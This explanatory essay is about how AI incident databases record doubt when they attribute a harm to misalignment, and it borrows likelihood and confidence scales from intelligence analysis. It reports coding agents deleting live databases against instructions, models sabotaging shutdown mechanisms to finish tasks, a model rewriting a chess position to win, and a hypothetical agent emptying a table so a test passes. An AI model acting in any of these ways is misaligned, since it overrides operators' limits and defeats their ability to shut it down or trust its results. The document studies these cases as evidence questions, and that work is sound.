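# Grading the evidence when an AI incident is attributed to misalignment

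## What a record claims when it names misalignment as the cause

An AI incident database is a public collection of short accounts of events in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused or nearly caused harm. Two well-known examples are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Both take their cases largely from the news. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) separates the documents about an event from the database's account of it. The documents are source reports, such as news stories, court filings and companies' own disclosures. The account is an incident record, which the database writes from one or more source reports. Researchers and policymakers search the records for trends, and engineers search them for failures they might prevent in their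 own products.

Many records also give a cause for the system's behavior, and this attribution is often the weakest part of the record. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that the databases do not collect what an investigator would need to find a cause: logs of the system's inputs and outputs, details of how the developer built it, and information about the tools it used.

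In April 2026, a coding agent (a program that uses a language model to write and run code with little supervision) deleted the entire live database of PocketOS, a small software company, along with the backups. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task. A few lines later, the same page calls it the agent's "autonomous decision". These are different causes, and nothing in the summary favours one over the other.

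### The rival causes

In an invented case, a programmer at an online shop asks a coding agent to get a failing software test to pass before the evening release, and tells it not to touch live data. An hour later the database of customer orders is gone, and there are at least four possible explanations.

The first is misalignment, in which the system's behaviour served a goal, or used means, that its developer or user did not intend, and neither inability nor misunderstanding explains it. For example, the agent might have emptied the orders table to make the test pass, even though it could see the ban on touching live data. The second is a capability failure, in which the system caused harm because it could not do or understand the task. The agent might have mistaken the live database for a practice copy, or lost track of the ban during a long session. The third is faulty instructions or a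 faulty environment. If a settings file labelled the live database "test", a careful human engineer might have deleted it too. The fourth is human misuse, in which a person used the agent to do harm. For example, a colleague with a grudge might have typed the order to delete.

The attribution matters because each explanation calls for a different repair, but more than one explanation can be true. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use similar categories in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, written for Google DeepMind. They call it misalignment when the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and a mistake when it does so without realising. They warn that their categories are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. For example, the settings file may have been wrong and the agent may also have ignored a warning. The probabilities of the rival causes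 therefore need not add up to 100 per cent, unless the record clearly refers to the main cause or the only one.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a search of public sources for AI systems that covertly pursue goals of their own, runs into the same difficulty with agents that delete files without being asked. The paper calls the boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals "inherently blurred", and its automated classifier has instructions to assume ordinary error when in doubt. That rule is sensible for counting cases because it reduces false alarms, but it would be harmful in a single record, where readers could not tell whether somebody had established that the cause was error or the editor had assigned that label by default. The paper also predicts that as models become more capable, mere incompetence will become a less plausible explanation for some of these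 deletions.

### Four propositions inside one attribution

"The agent deleted the database because it was misaligned" sounds like one claim. It contains at least four:

1. The event happened as described.
2. The system's action produced it.
3. The action served a goal that the developer or user did not intend, or used means that they had made known to be unwanted.
4. The system understood what it was doing.

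Ordinary evidence can settle the first two claims. Customers' complaints and the empty server establish the first, that the orders are gone. For the second, Atherton and McGregor have editors ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system's action. Editors can answer that from a server log showing that the deletion command came from the agent's account. But they would expect to find the same log line under any of the four rival causes.

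Propositions 3 and 4 can also come apart. An agent that mistakes the live database for a practice copy uses forbidden means without understanding that it does. An agent that deletes an obsolete database on a clear and legitimate order understands the action and serves no unintended goal. Misalignment, as defined above, needs both propositions to be true, and this limits what an editor can say about it. Suppose that the first two are certain, that the third has a probability of 60 per cent and the fourth of 70. If nobody knows how the third and fourth are related, a standard result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out confines the probability of both together:

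max(0, 0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(0.6, 0.7)

The answer is between 30 and 60 per cent. An editor who writes "95 per cent" because the deletion is beyond doubt has used the probability of proposition 2 for a different claim. Forensic scientists know this error well. A DNA profile may be strong evidence of whose cells are on a knife but provide little evidence of how they got there, and Gill (2019) insists that the value of the evidence for the first claim cannot be carried over to the second.

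EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot, is a real example of the same split. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot leak confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. What happened is public, but from the public evidence Ezell and colleagues can say only that Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's genuine request, or may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

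More data about a behaviour does not necessarily reveal its cause. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models, several of which sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a simple task. Propositions 1 and 2 are therefore very well supported, but the reason for the sabotage is less clear. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in an environment where others had reported such resistance. They traced the behaviour to a misguided attempt to complete what the model treated as its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance stopped. That is good evidence against a fixed drive for self-preservation that overrides everything else. It is weaker evidence that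 ambiguity was the whole cause, because a model might give some weight to staying switched on but more to an explicit order, and such a model would also stop resisting when given a clearer order.

Asking the system does not settle the matter either. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote a confession that Live Science quoted in its headline, *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Similarly, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes and, when its user questioned it, admitted to having acted without authorisation. A language model can generate such a confession afterwards from the visible facts of the deletion, whatever else did or did not happen when the command ran, so the confession does not prove proposition 4, even though it reads like proof.

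### Likelihood and confidence

An editor could put the chance of proposition 3 at 50 per cent from either of two quite different states of knowledge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with coins. One coin is known to be fair. The other has an unknown bias, and nobody has ever seen it tossed. The sensible probability of heads is 50 per cent for both, because there is no reason to favour either side.

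Suppose each coin is tossed once and both land heads. The estimate for the fair coin should stay at 1/2, but the estimate for the other should rise. If every possible bias was equally credible at the start, the probability of heads on the next toss after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so a single head raises the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3. A coin whose bias was unknown at first but that has landed heads 50 times in 100 falls between these two cases, because one more head raises its estimate only from 1/2 to 52/103, or about 50.5 per cent.

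Likelihood is the probability that the stated cause is the true one. Confidence is how solid the basis for that probability is, which depends on the quality, amount and agreement of the evidence. The economist John Maynard Keynes was referring to confidence in this sense when he wrote in 1921 of the "weight" of an argument, which grows with new evidence even when that evidence makes the conclusion less probable. Philosophers still disagree about how to represent it. Some give a coin known to be fair the single value 0.5 and a coin of unknown bias the whole range from 0 to 1. Others give each coin one number and represent the difference by how far new evidence would shift it. The width of the range is a flawed measure of confidence because it treats conflicting evidence like missing evidence. For example, two reliable witnesses who contradict each other about a coin's bias also leave a wide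 range. An editor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both camps accept that the two coins differ and that "50 per cent" alone does not show the difference.

High likelihood can also go with low confidence. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) describes how Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush in 2007 on a suspected reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden had no doubt that it belonged to a weapons program, but the CIA could find none of the other parts of such a program. He therefore gave the judgement with low confidence, and Bush decided against a strike. Similarly, an incident editor who believes that most deletions by coding agents are blunders might put capability failure at 90 per cent in a new case before seeing any evidence from it. That estimate may be reasonable, but it rests on earlier cases,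 and readers should be able to see that.

Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much the judgement would be likely to change with new information. Researchers can use the last of these to decide which records in an incident database are worth reopening.

A single label doesn't show how much evidence supports a judgement. Suppose two records are both labelled "possible misalignment". For the first, investigators have read the full logs and repeated the task two hundred times, and they remain evenly divided on the cause. The second is based on one angry social media post. If the developers publish a new log, it may reverse the second judgement and barely change the first, yet anyone who counts labels will count the two records alike.

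Combining likelihood and confidence into one score is no better, because very different cases can get the same score. If the two are multiplied, a likelihood of 0.9 with a confidence of 0.3 gives 0.27, and so does a likelihood of 0.3 with a confidence of 0.9. In the first case, thin evidence points strongly towards misalignment and somebody should investigate, while in the second, good evidence points away from it. Intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change ask their authors to keep the two judgements separate, and a database can do the same by grading each cause attribution once for likelihood and once for confidence.

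Two entries also make it safer to collect weak cases. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends a low threshold for reporting worrying behaviour inside AI companies, so that warnings surface before anyone has confirmed misalignment. If a database followed this advice but used a single label, many of its records would look like findings of misalignment.

### Whether misalignment is too vague to grade

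A critic could accept the point about coins but deny that it applies to misalignment, arguing that heads is a definite outcome while misalignment is too vague to have a probability.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) supply much of the material for this objection in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They complain that researchers have a definition of scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, but no clear theory of what would count as evidence of it. They compare the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language, when researchers assumed they would know language when they saw it. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded sessions with a chimpanzee named Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. One of the paper's AI examples is an experiment on cheating at chess, in which one model tried to rewrite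 the board position in 74 per cent of its games. They accept this as hacking, but the experimenters' definition also included moves that were merely unexpected, which may simply have been bad moves.

Definitions of misalignment differ widely. Shah and colleagues count harm as misalignment when it has "intrinsic" reasons that the designers would not endorse, meaning factors present in the system or its training, even if the model could not put them into words. A loan-scoring program with a statistical bias against a minority qualifies, but a chatbot that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral does not, because the reason lies outside the system. Under this broad definition, the deletion at the online shop might be misalignment even if the model understood nothing in the everyday sense, whereas hardly any deletion would qualify under a definition that requires a covert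 strategy. Two editors who agree on every line of the log could therefore assign very different probabilities to misalignment.

The objection holds for the word itself, but not for every claim the word can stand for. Summerfield and colleagues themselves break scheming down into separate claims: that a system's goals diverge from human ones, that it pursues them without instruction, that it hides them because it knows they diverge, and that it knows it is an AI system and may try to influence its own training. A record can likewise state a claim that evidence could count against, and grade only that claim. In the invented case, it might read: "The agent deleted the orders database to make the test pass, although the ban on touching live data and the database's live status were both in the text it was working from."

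Investigators with access could test that. They could check the log to see whether both facts were in the text, and rerun the task with the ban repeated beside the request. If the deletions stopped, a lost or badly worded instruction would become a more likely cause. They could also change the test so that an empty table no longer passed it. If that stopped the deletions, the suspicion about the agent's goal would be stronger.

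The word "understood" needs the same treatment. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent's cognitive errors as observable flaws in its behaviour, without assuming a human-like mind. Proposition 4 can similarly mean that the relevant information was available to the system and that its actions changed when the information did. The grade need not depend on whether the agent understood in any further sense.

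A limitation of this reply is that each grade applies only to one narrow sentence. If two databases file different sentences under "misalignment", it makes no sense to average their figures. When the sources give too little information for an editor to write such a sentence, the editor should not assign a likelihood to propositions 3 and 4.

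## How existing databases record doubt about causes

Public databases rarely grade a claim as narrow as the one about the orders database. When editors doubt a cause, they show it with an adverb in the title, a label from a short list or a rating from a language model. Readers can judge these methods by whether they separate likelihood from confidence, whether each judgement can be traced to a particular source, and whether an editor could use them to record misalignment as distinct from simple system failure.

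### Wording and notes in the AI Incident Database

In their current guide, dated 1 October 2026, Atherton and McGregor describe the AI Incident Database as a record of public allegations, which its editors do not adjudicate. The editors therefore express doubt through their wording. They write "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" when the source is an accusation or a pending lawsuit. If a company admits the event, they state the event outright but stay cautious about a disputed cause. They can report a court's or regulator's finding as a finding, but they keep "allegedly" if a case is settled without an admission.

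This wording shows who has established a claim, but not how likely it is to be true. It also applies to a whole sentence, so readers can't tell which part is in doubt. In an invented title such as "Coding Agent Reportedly Deleted Customer Orders to Pass a Test", the doubt might be about whether the orders were deleted, whether the agent deleted them, or why.

The guide also ranks sources for the report on which editors base a new record. They should prefer a primary public document, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing or a company's disclosure, followed by independent reporting with clear sourcing, then specialised or local sources with unique facts, and finally a firsthand social media post if there is no other direct evidence. The ranking resembles a set of evidence tiers, but editors use it only to choose a document, and the record carries no grade based on it. Placing company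 disclosures in the top class also makes more sense for evidence of what happened than for evidence of why. Atherton and McGregor themselves warn that institutions can be self-protective about responsibility in their own documents.

The AI Incident Database's record of a December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business includes conflicting reports about the cause. In the Financial Times, anonymous Amazon employees blamed Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. The record gives no estimate of which account is right. The two are also compatible, because loose access controls could explain why the tool was able to do damage without explaining why it issued a damaging command.

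Editors can explain a dispute in a note, but notes are optional, and Atherton and McGregor want them used sparingly. They also tell editors to keep speculative motives out of the description, which is prudent but leaves no regular place for good evidence about a system's goal. The guide's three analytical lenses (misuse, failure and security) do not provide one either. "Failure" covers anything harmful that a system does contrary to its intended task or to reasonable expectations, so it includes both an agent that empties a database table to pass a test and one that mistakes the live database for a practice copy.

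Editors still have to judge causes sometimes. They file a new event in the database as a "variant" of an old one only if the system is the same and the harms and "causative factors" are substantially similar. An editor who links two deletions this way has judged that their causes are similar, although neither record has to state a cause. Atherton and McGregor recommend a looser link when the mechanisms differ substantially or the system is unknown.

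In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the core editing method does not explicitly address such uncertainty. They also distinguish facts that are unavailable to an editor, such as those in a log the developer is withholding, from facts that nobody can recover, such as those in a log that is corrupt or destroyed. The word "reportedly" does not distinguish the two cases. The difference matters for confidence, because a judgement made without seeing a log that still exists could change a great deal once the log is available.

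### Labels for intent and cause

Paeth and colleagues leave uncertainty to taxonomies, which are sets of labels that specialists apply to incidents already in the database. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, made two of these taxonomies.

The AI Incident Database's CSETv0 taxonomy has a field called "Probable level of intent". Annotators choose "accident" when the evidence shows, or makes very probable, that unexpected behaviour by the system led to the harm. They choose "deliberate or expected" when equally strong evidence indicates that the system did roughly what somebody responsible for it expected. They choose "unclear" when the evidence is contradictory or too thin. The database's *CSETv0* page lists 72 incidents as "accident", 24 as "unclear" and 4 as "deliberate or expected".

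The field therefore combines likelihood and confidence in one label. Both the case that left investigators evenly divided after two hundred repetitions and the case known only from an angry post would be labelled "unclear". The field also records the intent of the people responsible. If an agent deleted the orders to satisfy a test, against everyone's wishes, the correct label would be "accident", which most readers would take to mean a mistake.

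A separate field for causative factors comes closer to recording misalignment. Its most common value, given to 45 incidents, is "specification", meaning that the system's behaviour "did not align with the true intentions of its designer, operator, etc". This is much broader than misalignment because it also covers errors such as a translation program garbling a sentence, so the 45 incidents are not a count of misaligned systems. Another 22 incidents are marked "unknown/unclear", and the field has no way to grade doubt about the causes of the rest.

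CSET's second taxonomy covers narrower questions. According to the definitions on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, annotators answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether the technology can be directly and clearly linked to the harm. This question concerns proposition 2, that the system's action produced the event. Annotators also record whether people developed or deployed the AI to cause the harm. The taxonomy has no field for why the system behaved as it did.

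The second taxonomy's practice of having two annotators classify every incident independently is worth keeping. Their disagreements could give a rough measure of the range of reasonable opinion, which Friedman and Zeckhauser treat as one component of confidence. But CSET has stopped annotating, after covering nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database had reached incident number 1618 by the end of July 2026.

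CSET's later research still focuses on human intent. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, sorts incidents into six mechanisms, three intentional (harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems) and three unintentional (AI failures, failures of human oversight and harm from the way a system fits into its setting). Misalignment has no separate category and would probably be classed as an AI failure, which Hoffmann defines as an error, malfunction or bias. Outsiders seldom see how developers made their decisions, so in borderline cases Hoffmann assumes that harm was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. In a single record, this default has the same drawback as the default to ordinary error in *Scheming in the wild*.

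### "Known" and "potential" causes

Of these schemes, only the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy is designed to express doubt about technical causes. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) sets out a procedure for inferring what the press usually leaves out from what it usually reports.

Annotators start with the system's goal, such as translation, which is normally plain from the news reports. They retrieve earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal, and use those and expert knowledge to infer how the system in question was built. Pittaras and McGregor write this step as

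M | I, G, M_H, T

where M stands for the system's likely methods, given the incident's reports I, the goal G, the methods M_H recorded for similar incidents and technical knowledge T. The annotators then narrow the earlier incidents to those with the same methods, and infer the technical failure in the same way. They attach to each label a passage from a report, a comment with their reasons if needed, and one of two modifiers, "known" or "potential".

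The AI Incident Database's *GMF* taxonomy is the best of the schemes at tying a judgement to a source, because its classifications come with supporting passages. Its page defines a "known" failure as one that "almost certainly" contributed to the incident and a "potential" failure as one that "probably" did. Pittaras and McGregor call these two words confidence modifiers, but they measure likelihood, not the strength of the evidence. An annotator may use the same modifier, "potential", after reading a detailed account of the system or after noticing a resemblance to older cases.

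Annotators who reason from older cases can also repeat earlier guesses. Suppose annotators have attributed twenty deletions by coding agents to poor training data, mostly by guesswork. The annotator of the twenty-first retrieves those twenty, finds the pattern persuasive and adds the same label. The database then has twenty-one incidents with that cause, although nobody has learned anything new about the first twenty. Someone who only counts labels would miss this, even if the annotator explained it in a careful comment.

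Pittaras and McGregor first tried the scheme on 41 incidents, about 12 per cent of the database at the time. Of the labels, 48.68 per cent were "known" and 51.32 per cent "potential". It would be wrong to conclude that annotators were nearly certain about half of the causes, because the figures also include goals and methods. An incident had on average 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes, or 7.41 labels in all, of which about 3.61 were "known". If every goal was "known", then for methods and failure causes together the share was

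(3.61 − 1.20) / (2.43 + 3.78) ≈ 39 per cent

Paeth and colleagues report that by 2024 annotators had applied the taxonomy to 188 incidents, and that the database used it to build risk checklists that let developers look up past failures of similar systems. The *GMF* page lists the five most common failures under each modifier. "Misinformation generation hazard" is among the "known" failures, while "limited dataset" and "underfitting" (a model too simple for its data) appear only among the "potential" ones. This makes sense because anyone can see misinformation in a system's output, but outsiders can only infer how its developers trained it. They would usually have to infer misalignment too.

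None of these common labels refers to misalignment, but the list is open, so an annotator could add it. The modifiers are a harder problem because the weakest is "probably". An annotator who sees a 20 per cent chance that misalignment was the cause must either leave it out or overstate it, even if it is the explanation that most needs investigation.

### The MIT tracker's confidence rating

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) AI Incident Tracker uses a large language model to classify incidents. It covers 1,600 incidents, all from the AI Incident Database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* In the tool's first version, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), a model summarised the reports on an incident and assigned its labels, and a second request to the model produced scores for the severity of the harm. The tool stored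 a short justification for every classification. It also gave its analysis of each incident a confidence rating, based on whether the reports held enough information to classify the incident reliably.

That rating was the closest thing in these databases to confidence in the sense used here, because it depended on the evidence and could be low even when one label looked probable. But it applied to the incident as a whole. Reports may describe a deletion and the damage it caused in detail and contain almost nothing about why the agent did it, so a high rating for the incident could make the stated cause look better supported than it was.

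The MIT AI Risk Initiative seems to have dropped its confidence rating. Its *Incident View* offered an "assessment of information quality/confidence in analysis", and the Initiative still promised "classification confidence" in a later version of the page. The current description mentions neither and offers a list of possible causes identified by the model. A list is better than a single cause if it reminds readers that other explanations are possible. Without likelihoods, however, it does not distinguish a remote possibility from the obvious explanation, and without a confidence rating readers cannot tell whether the model had a court filing to work from or two paragraphs of news.

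The risk taxonomy on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page has one subdomain that corresponds roughly to misalignment (7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values") and another that corresponds roughly to capability failure (7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness"). The page shows 261 incidents in domain 7. Of these, 253 are in subdomain 7.3, which leaves eight for the other four subdomains combined, including 7.1.

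The eight are not a reliable upper limit on misalignment. When the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested the method, models had to choose a single category in each taxonomy, so a model that rated capability failure slightly more plausible than misalignment would choose 7.3 and leave misalignment unrecorded. The same taxonomy has separate fields for the entity behind a risk and for intent. The combination of "AI" and "intentional" does not necessarily indicate misalignment, because the definition of "intentional" also covers an AI that people deliberately programmed to deceive.

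The test used ten incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified them separately and then agreed on a consensus, using only the reports that the models also received. On the causal labels, which cover intent and the stage at which the harm arose, all eight models matched the consensus at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. This is evidence that models can read incident reports about as consistently as people do, but it doesn't show that the causes are right, because reviewers and models could agree perfectly even if all ten reports were wrong about the cause.

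The MIT team suggests that a future version could score the relevance of every category, which would also record the second-best match. The scores would still need a definition, because a relevance of 0.6 for subdomain 7.1 might mean a 60 per cent chance of misalignment, or only that the reports discuss misalignment at length.

### Machine-written reasons in the OECD monitor

The OECD monitor also relies on language models, and it takes its cases only from news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a model decides whether each article describes an incident, which involves actual harm, or a hazard, which involves potential harm. If articles about the same event get different labels, the event is given the most common one. Another model writes the title and summary from three articles, chosen by their outlets' ranking. The OECD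 does not independently verify the information.

Each article has a machine-written reason for its label beneath it, so a reader can trace the label to a source. However, the reason concerns whether harm occurred, and any remark about the cause is incidental. The OECD's entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) collects fifteen articles about the search for scheming published as *Scheming in the wild*. The cause is "malfunction" in one reason and "misuse or malfunction" in another, while in a third the systems "deliberately disobey" their users. The entry has no field where an editor could compare or grade these different causes. *Scheming in the wild* expresses doubts about telling error from misalignment, but the entry's summary omits them.

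The entry also shows why a majority of articles is a poor guide to confidence. Fourteen of the fifteen articles are labeled "incident" and one is labeled "hazard", but all fifteen describe the same study, and two have the same headline. Agreement raises confidence only to the extent that the sources had independent access to the facts, which a count of articles cannot show.

Timing makes the problem worse. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the models write the summary when the event first enters the database. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. The best evidence about a cause, such as a developer's analysis of its logs or an outside investigation, often takes weeks or months, so the first account may stay in place even if later evidence contradicts it. An OECD entry of 14 September 2026 opens by stating that systems from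 OpenAI and Anthropic "autonomously escaped controls", and it gives no grade for the evidence behind that claim.

### Proposals for graded fields

No public AI incident database appears to have adopted a graded field for causes in 2026, but some databases of security breaches and terrorist attacks have confidence fields. *Scheming in the wild* scores social media transcripts from 0 to 9. Recent proposals for AI incidents mostly grade something other than causes. For example, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* adjusts confidence to the available data, but only for judgements about trends in harm across many incidents.

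Singh's *Dominant-Harm-Anchored Severity Scoring Engine for AI Incident Classification* proposes a severity score that can be lowered, but never raised, according to confidence in the attribution, the state of the investigation and the quality of the evidence. This would reduce the scores of alarming claims with little evidence, and a separate confidence band would trigger human review when confidence is low. But the score would mix how bad an event was with how much is known about it, so a disaster that nobody had yet investigated could receive the same score as a minor accident with complete logs.

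## Likelihood and confidence in intelligence analysis

These proposals leave open how to state a judgement about a hidden cause so that readers can tell both how probable it is and how good the evidence is. Intelligence agencies have worked on this problem for decades, and much of their present practice goes back to a misunderstanding in 1951.

In March 1951, a joint estimate by US intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the estimate, recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members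 what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 per cent to 80 per cent, although they had all agreed to the wording.

Kent and a colleague responded with a chart that attached odds to expressions of likelihood. They first listed eleven expressions, but gave that up because their evidence was too inexact for such fine distinctions. The final chart has five: "almost certain" (93 per cent, give or take 6), "probable" (75, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50, give or take 10), "probably not" (30, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7, give or take 5). Kent wanted to reserve the bare word "possible" for important matters that are neither certain nor ruled out, but whose odds can't be estimated from the evidence. An incident editor could use it the same way, for a claim of misalignment that nobody has enough information to grade.

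Kent also objected to "reportedly", one of the adverbs that editors of the AI Incident Database use to express doubt. He argued that the word alone doesn't indicate how likely a claim is to be true, because the reports an analyst reads each day range from almost certain truth to almost certain nonsense.

### The American and British scales

Kent never persuaded his colleagues to adopt the chart as a standard, but US analysts now have a compulsory one. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. It requires analysts who express a likelihood to use one of two sets of terms. The British equivalent is the Probability Yardstick, which appears in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) by the Professional Head of Intelligence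 Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts.

| US terms | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | about 25–35% |
| roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% |
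| likely; probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | about 80–90% |
| almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | about 95% to below 100% |

The same word can mean different things on the two scales. A US analyst may call a 40 per cent probability "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility". The IPCC starts "likely" at 66 per cent instead of 55. A database that borrows these words therefore has to print its own ranges beside them.

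The US ranges meet at their edges, so a probability of exactly 20 per cent is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British ranges have gaps between them, so no term covers 22 or 37 per cent. The gaps keep neighbouring terms distinct and spare analysts arguments over a percentage point or two at a boundary. But "realistic possibility" stops short of 50 per cent and "likely" starts at about 55, so the British yardstick has no term for investigators who are evenly divided over a disputed cause.

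Both governments ask analysts to state confidence separately from likelihood. ODNI relates confidence to the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and to the analyst's understanding of the topic. It does not allow analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. For the online shop, an analyst could write: "The agent probably deleted the orders to make the test pass. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because we have seen only part of the log." With "we have low confidence that the agent probably deleted the orders to make the test pass", readers could not tell whether "low confidence" was meant to reduce the probability.

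The directive does not define low, moderate and high confidence. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, gave the usual definitions in its 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. High confidence generally means the information is of high quality or the nature of the question allows a solid judgement, although the judgement may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but is not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or analysts have serious concerns about the sources.

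These definitions did not end the confusion. Researchers at the National Intelligence University reviewed the practice in 2019 and found that most agencies used the same three levels but disagreed on the criteria. All of them gave the most weight to the quality of the sources, but some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was and whether someone might be deceiving them. "Moderate" seemed to have become the default, and senior readers were unsure what the levels meant. The researchers thought the problem was serious enough to list replacing the levels as an option.

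British analysts choose among the same three levels using an evaluation tool that covers the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. That statement would be the most useful part for an incident database, because it could show whether the developer is withholding a log or the log no longer exists.

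Two other ODNI rules suit attributions of cause. Analysts must separate what their sources establish from their own assumptions, and they should identify and assess plausible alternative explanations. An editor of an incident record would have to consider rival causes before attributing the incident to misalignment.

### Which combinations make sense

Whether analysts can sensibly call an event almost certain and also have low confidence in that judgement depends on what "confidence" means. NIU considers the combination nonsensical and gives an invented example, in which analysts judge that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow but have low confidence in this judgement. Michael Hayden, however, had no doubt about the purpose of the Syrian reactor but gave the president a low-confidence assessment of it.

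Of the components that Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish, responsiveness to new information matters most to somebody deciding whether to act now or wait. If confidence means only that, high likelihood does limit how low it can be. On average, analysts should expect new evidence to leave their estimate where it is, because otherwise they should already have moved it. Let p be the present probability that a judgement is true, and q the chance that new evidence will bring it down to 50 per cent or less. In those cases the probability that the judgement is false will be at least 0.5, while its average over all cases must equal 1 − p. Therefore

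0.5 × q ≤ 1 − p, or q ≤ 2(1 − p)

If the probability of misalignment is put at 99 per cent, the chance that new evidence will lower it to 50 per cent or less is at most 2 per cent. That limit rises to 20 per cent for a probability of 90 per cent, and to 80 per cent for a probability of 60 per cent. An editor who writes that misalignment is "almost certain" therefore cannot also expect the next log to overturn the judgement.

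But low confidence can also mean that the evidence from the case itself is poor. The pairing then makes sense, as it did for the editor who judged a new deletion by earlier ones. An editor has to say which meaning applies, because the two lead readers to different conclusions.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether people can use these distinctions. In one experiment, each component of confidence separately affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. In another, inexperienced forecasters consistently told the components apart. These results suggest that the confusion NIU describes comes at least partly from unclear definitions, which a database can avoid.

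### Grading sources with the Admiralty code

A confidence level applies to a conclusion. Many armed forces use the Admiralty code to grade each piece of information behind it. British naval intelligence developed the code during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. The code gives each piece a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content.

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
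|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends on the source's record, and the number depends mainly on whether the information fits with what independent sources report. Analysts are supposed to choose them separately. If an unknown person posts a screenshot of the shop's agent deleting the orders, and the server log independently confirms the deletion, the post is F1. If a company with a record of accurate statements denies a deletion that the same log shows, its denial might be B5. F and 6 mean that nobody has a basis for a rating, so the lowest ratings are E and 5. Many incident reports would get an F, since the people who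 post them have often never reported an incident before.

In practice, raters let one rating influence the other. Baker, McKendry and Mace reported in 1968 that most codes paired matching ratings (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and few combined a reliable source with doubtful information or the reverse. Miron, Patten and Halpin found in 1978 that raters may use the reliability of the source as a cue to the credibility of the information, but not the other way round. Some of this agreement is natural because reliable sources tend to supply true information. But when the letter nearly determines the number, the number adds little information.

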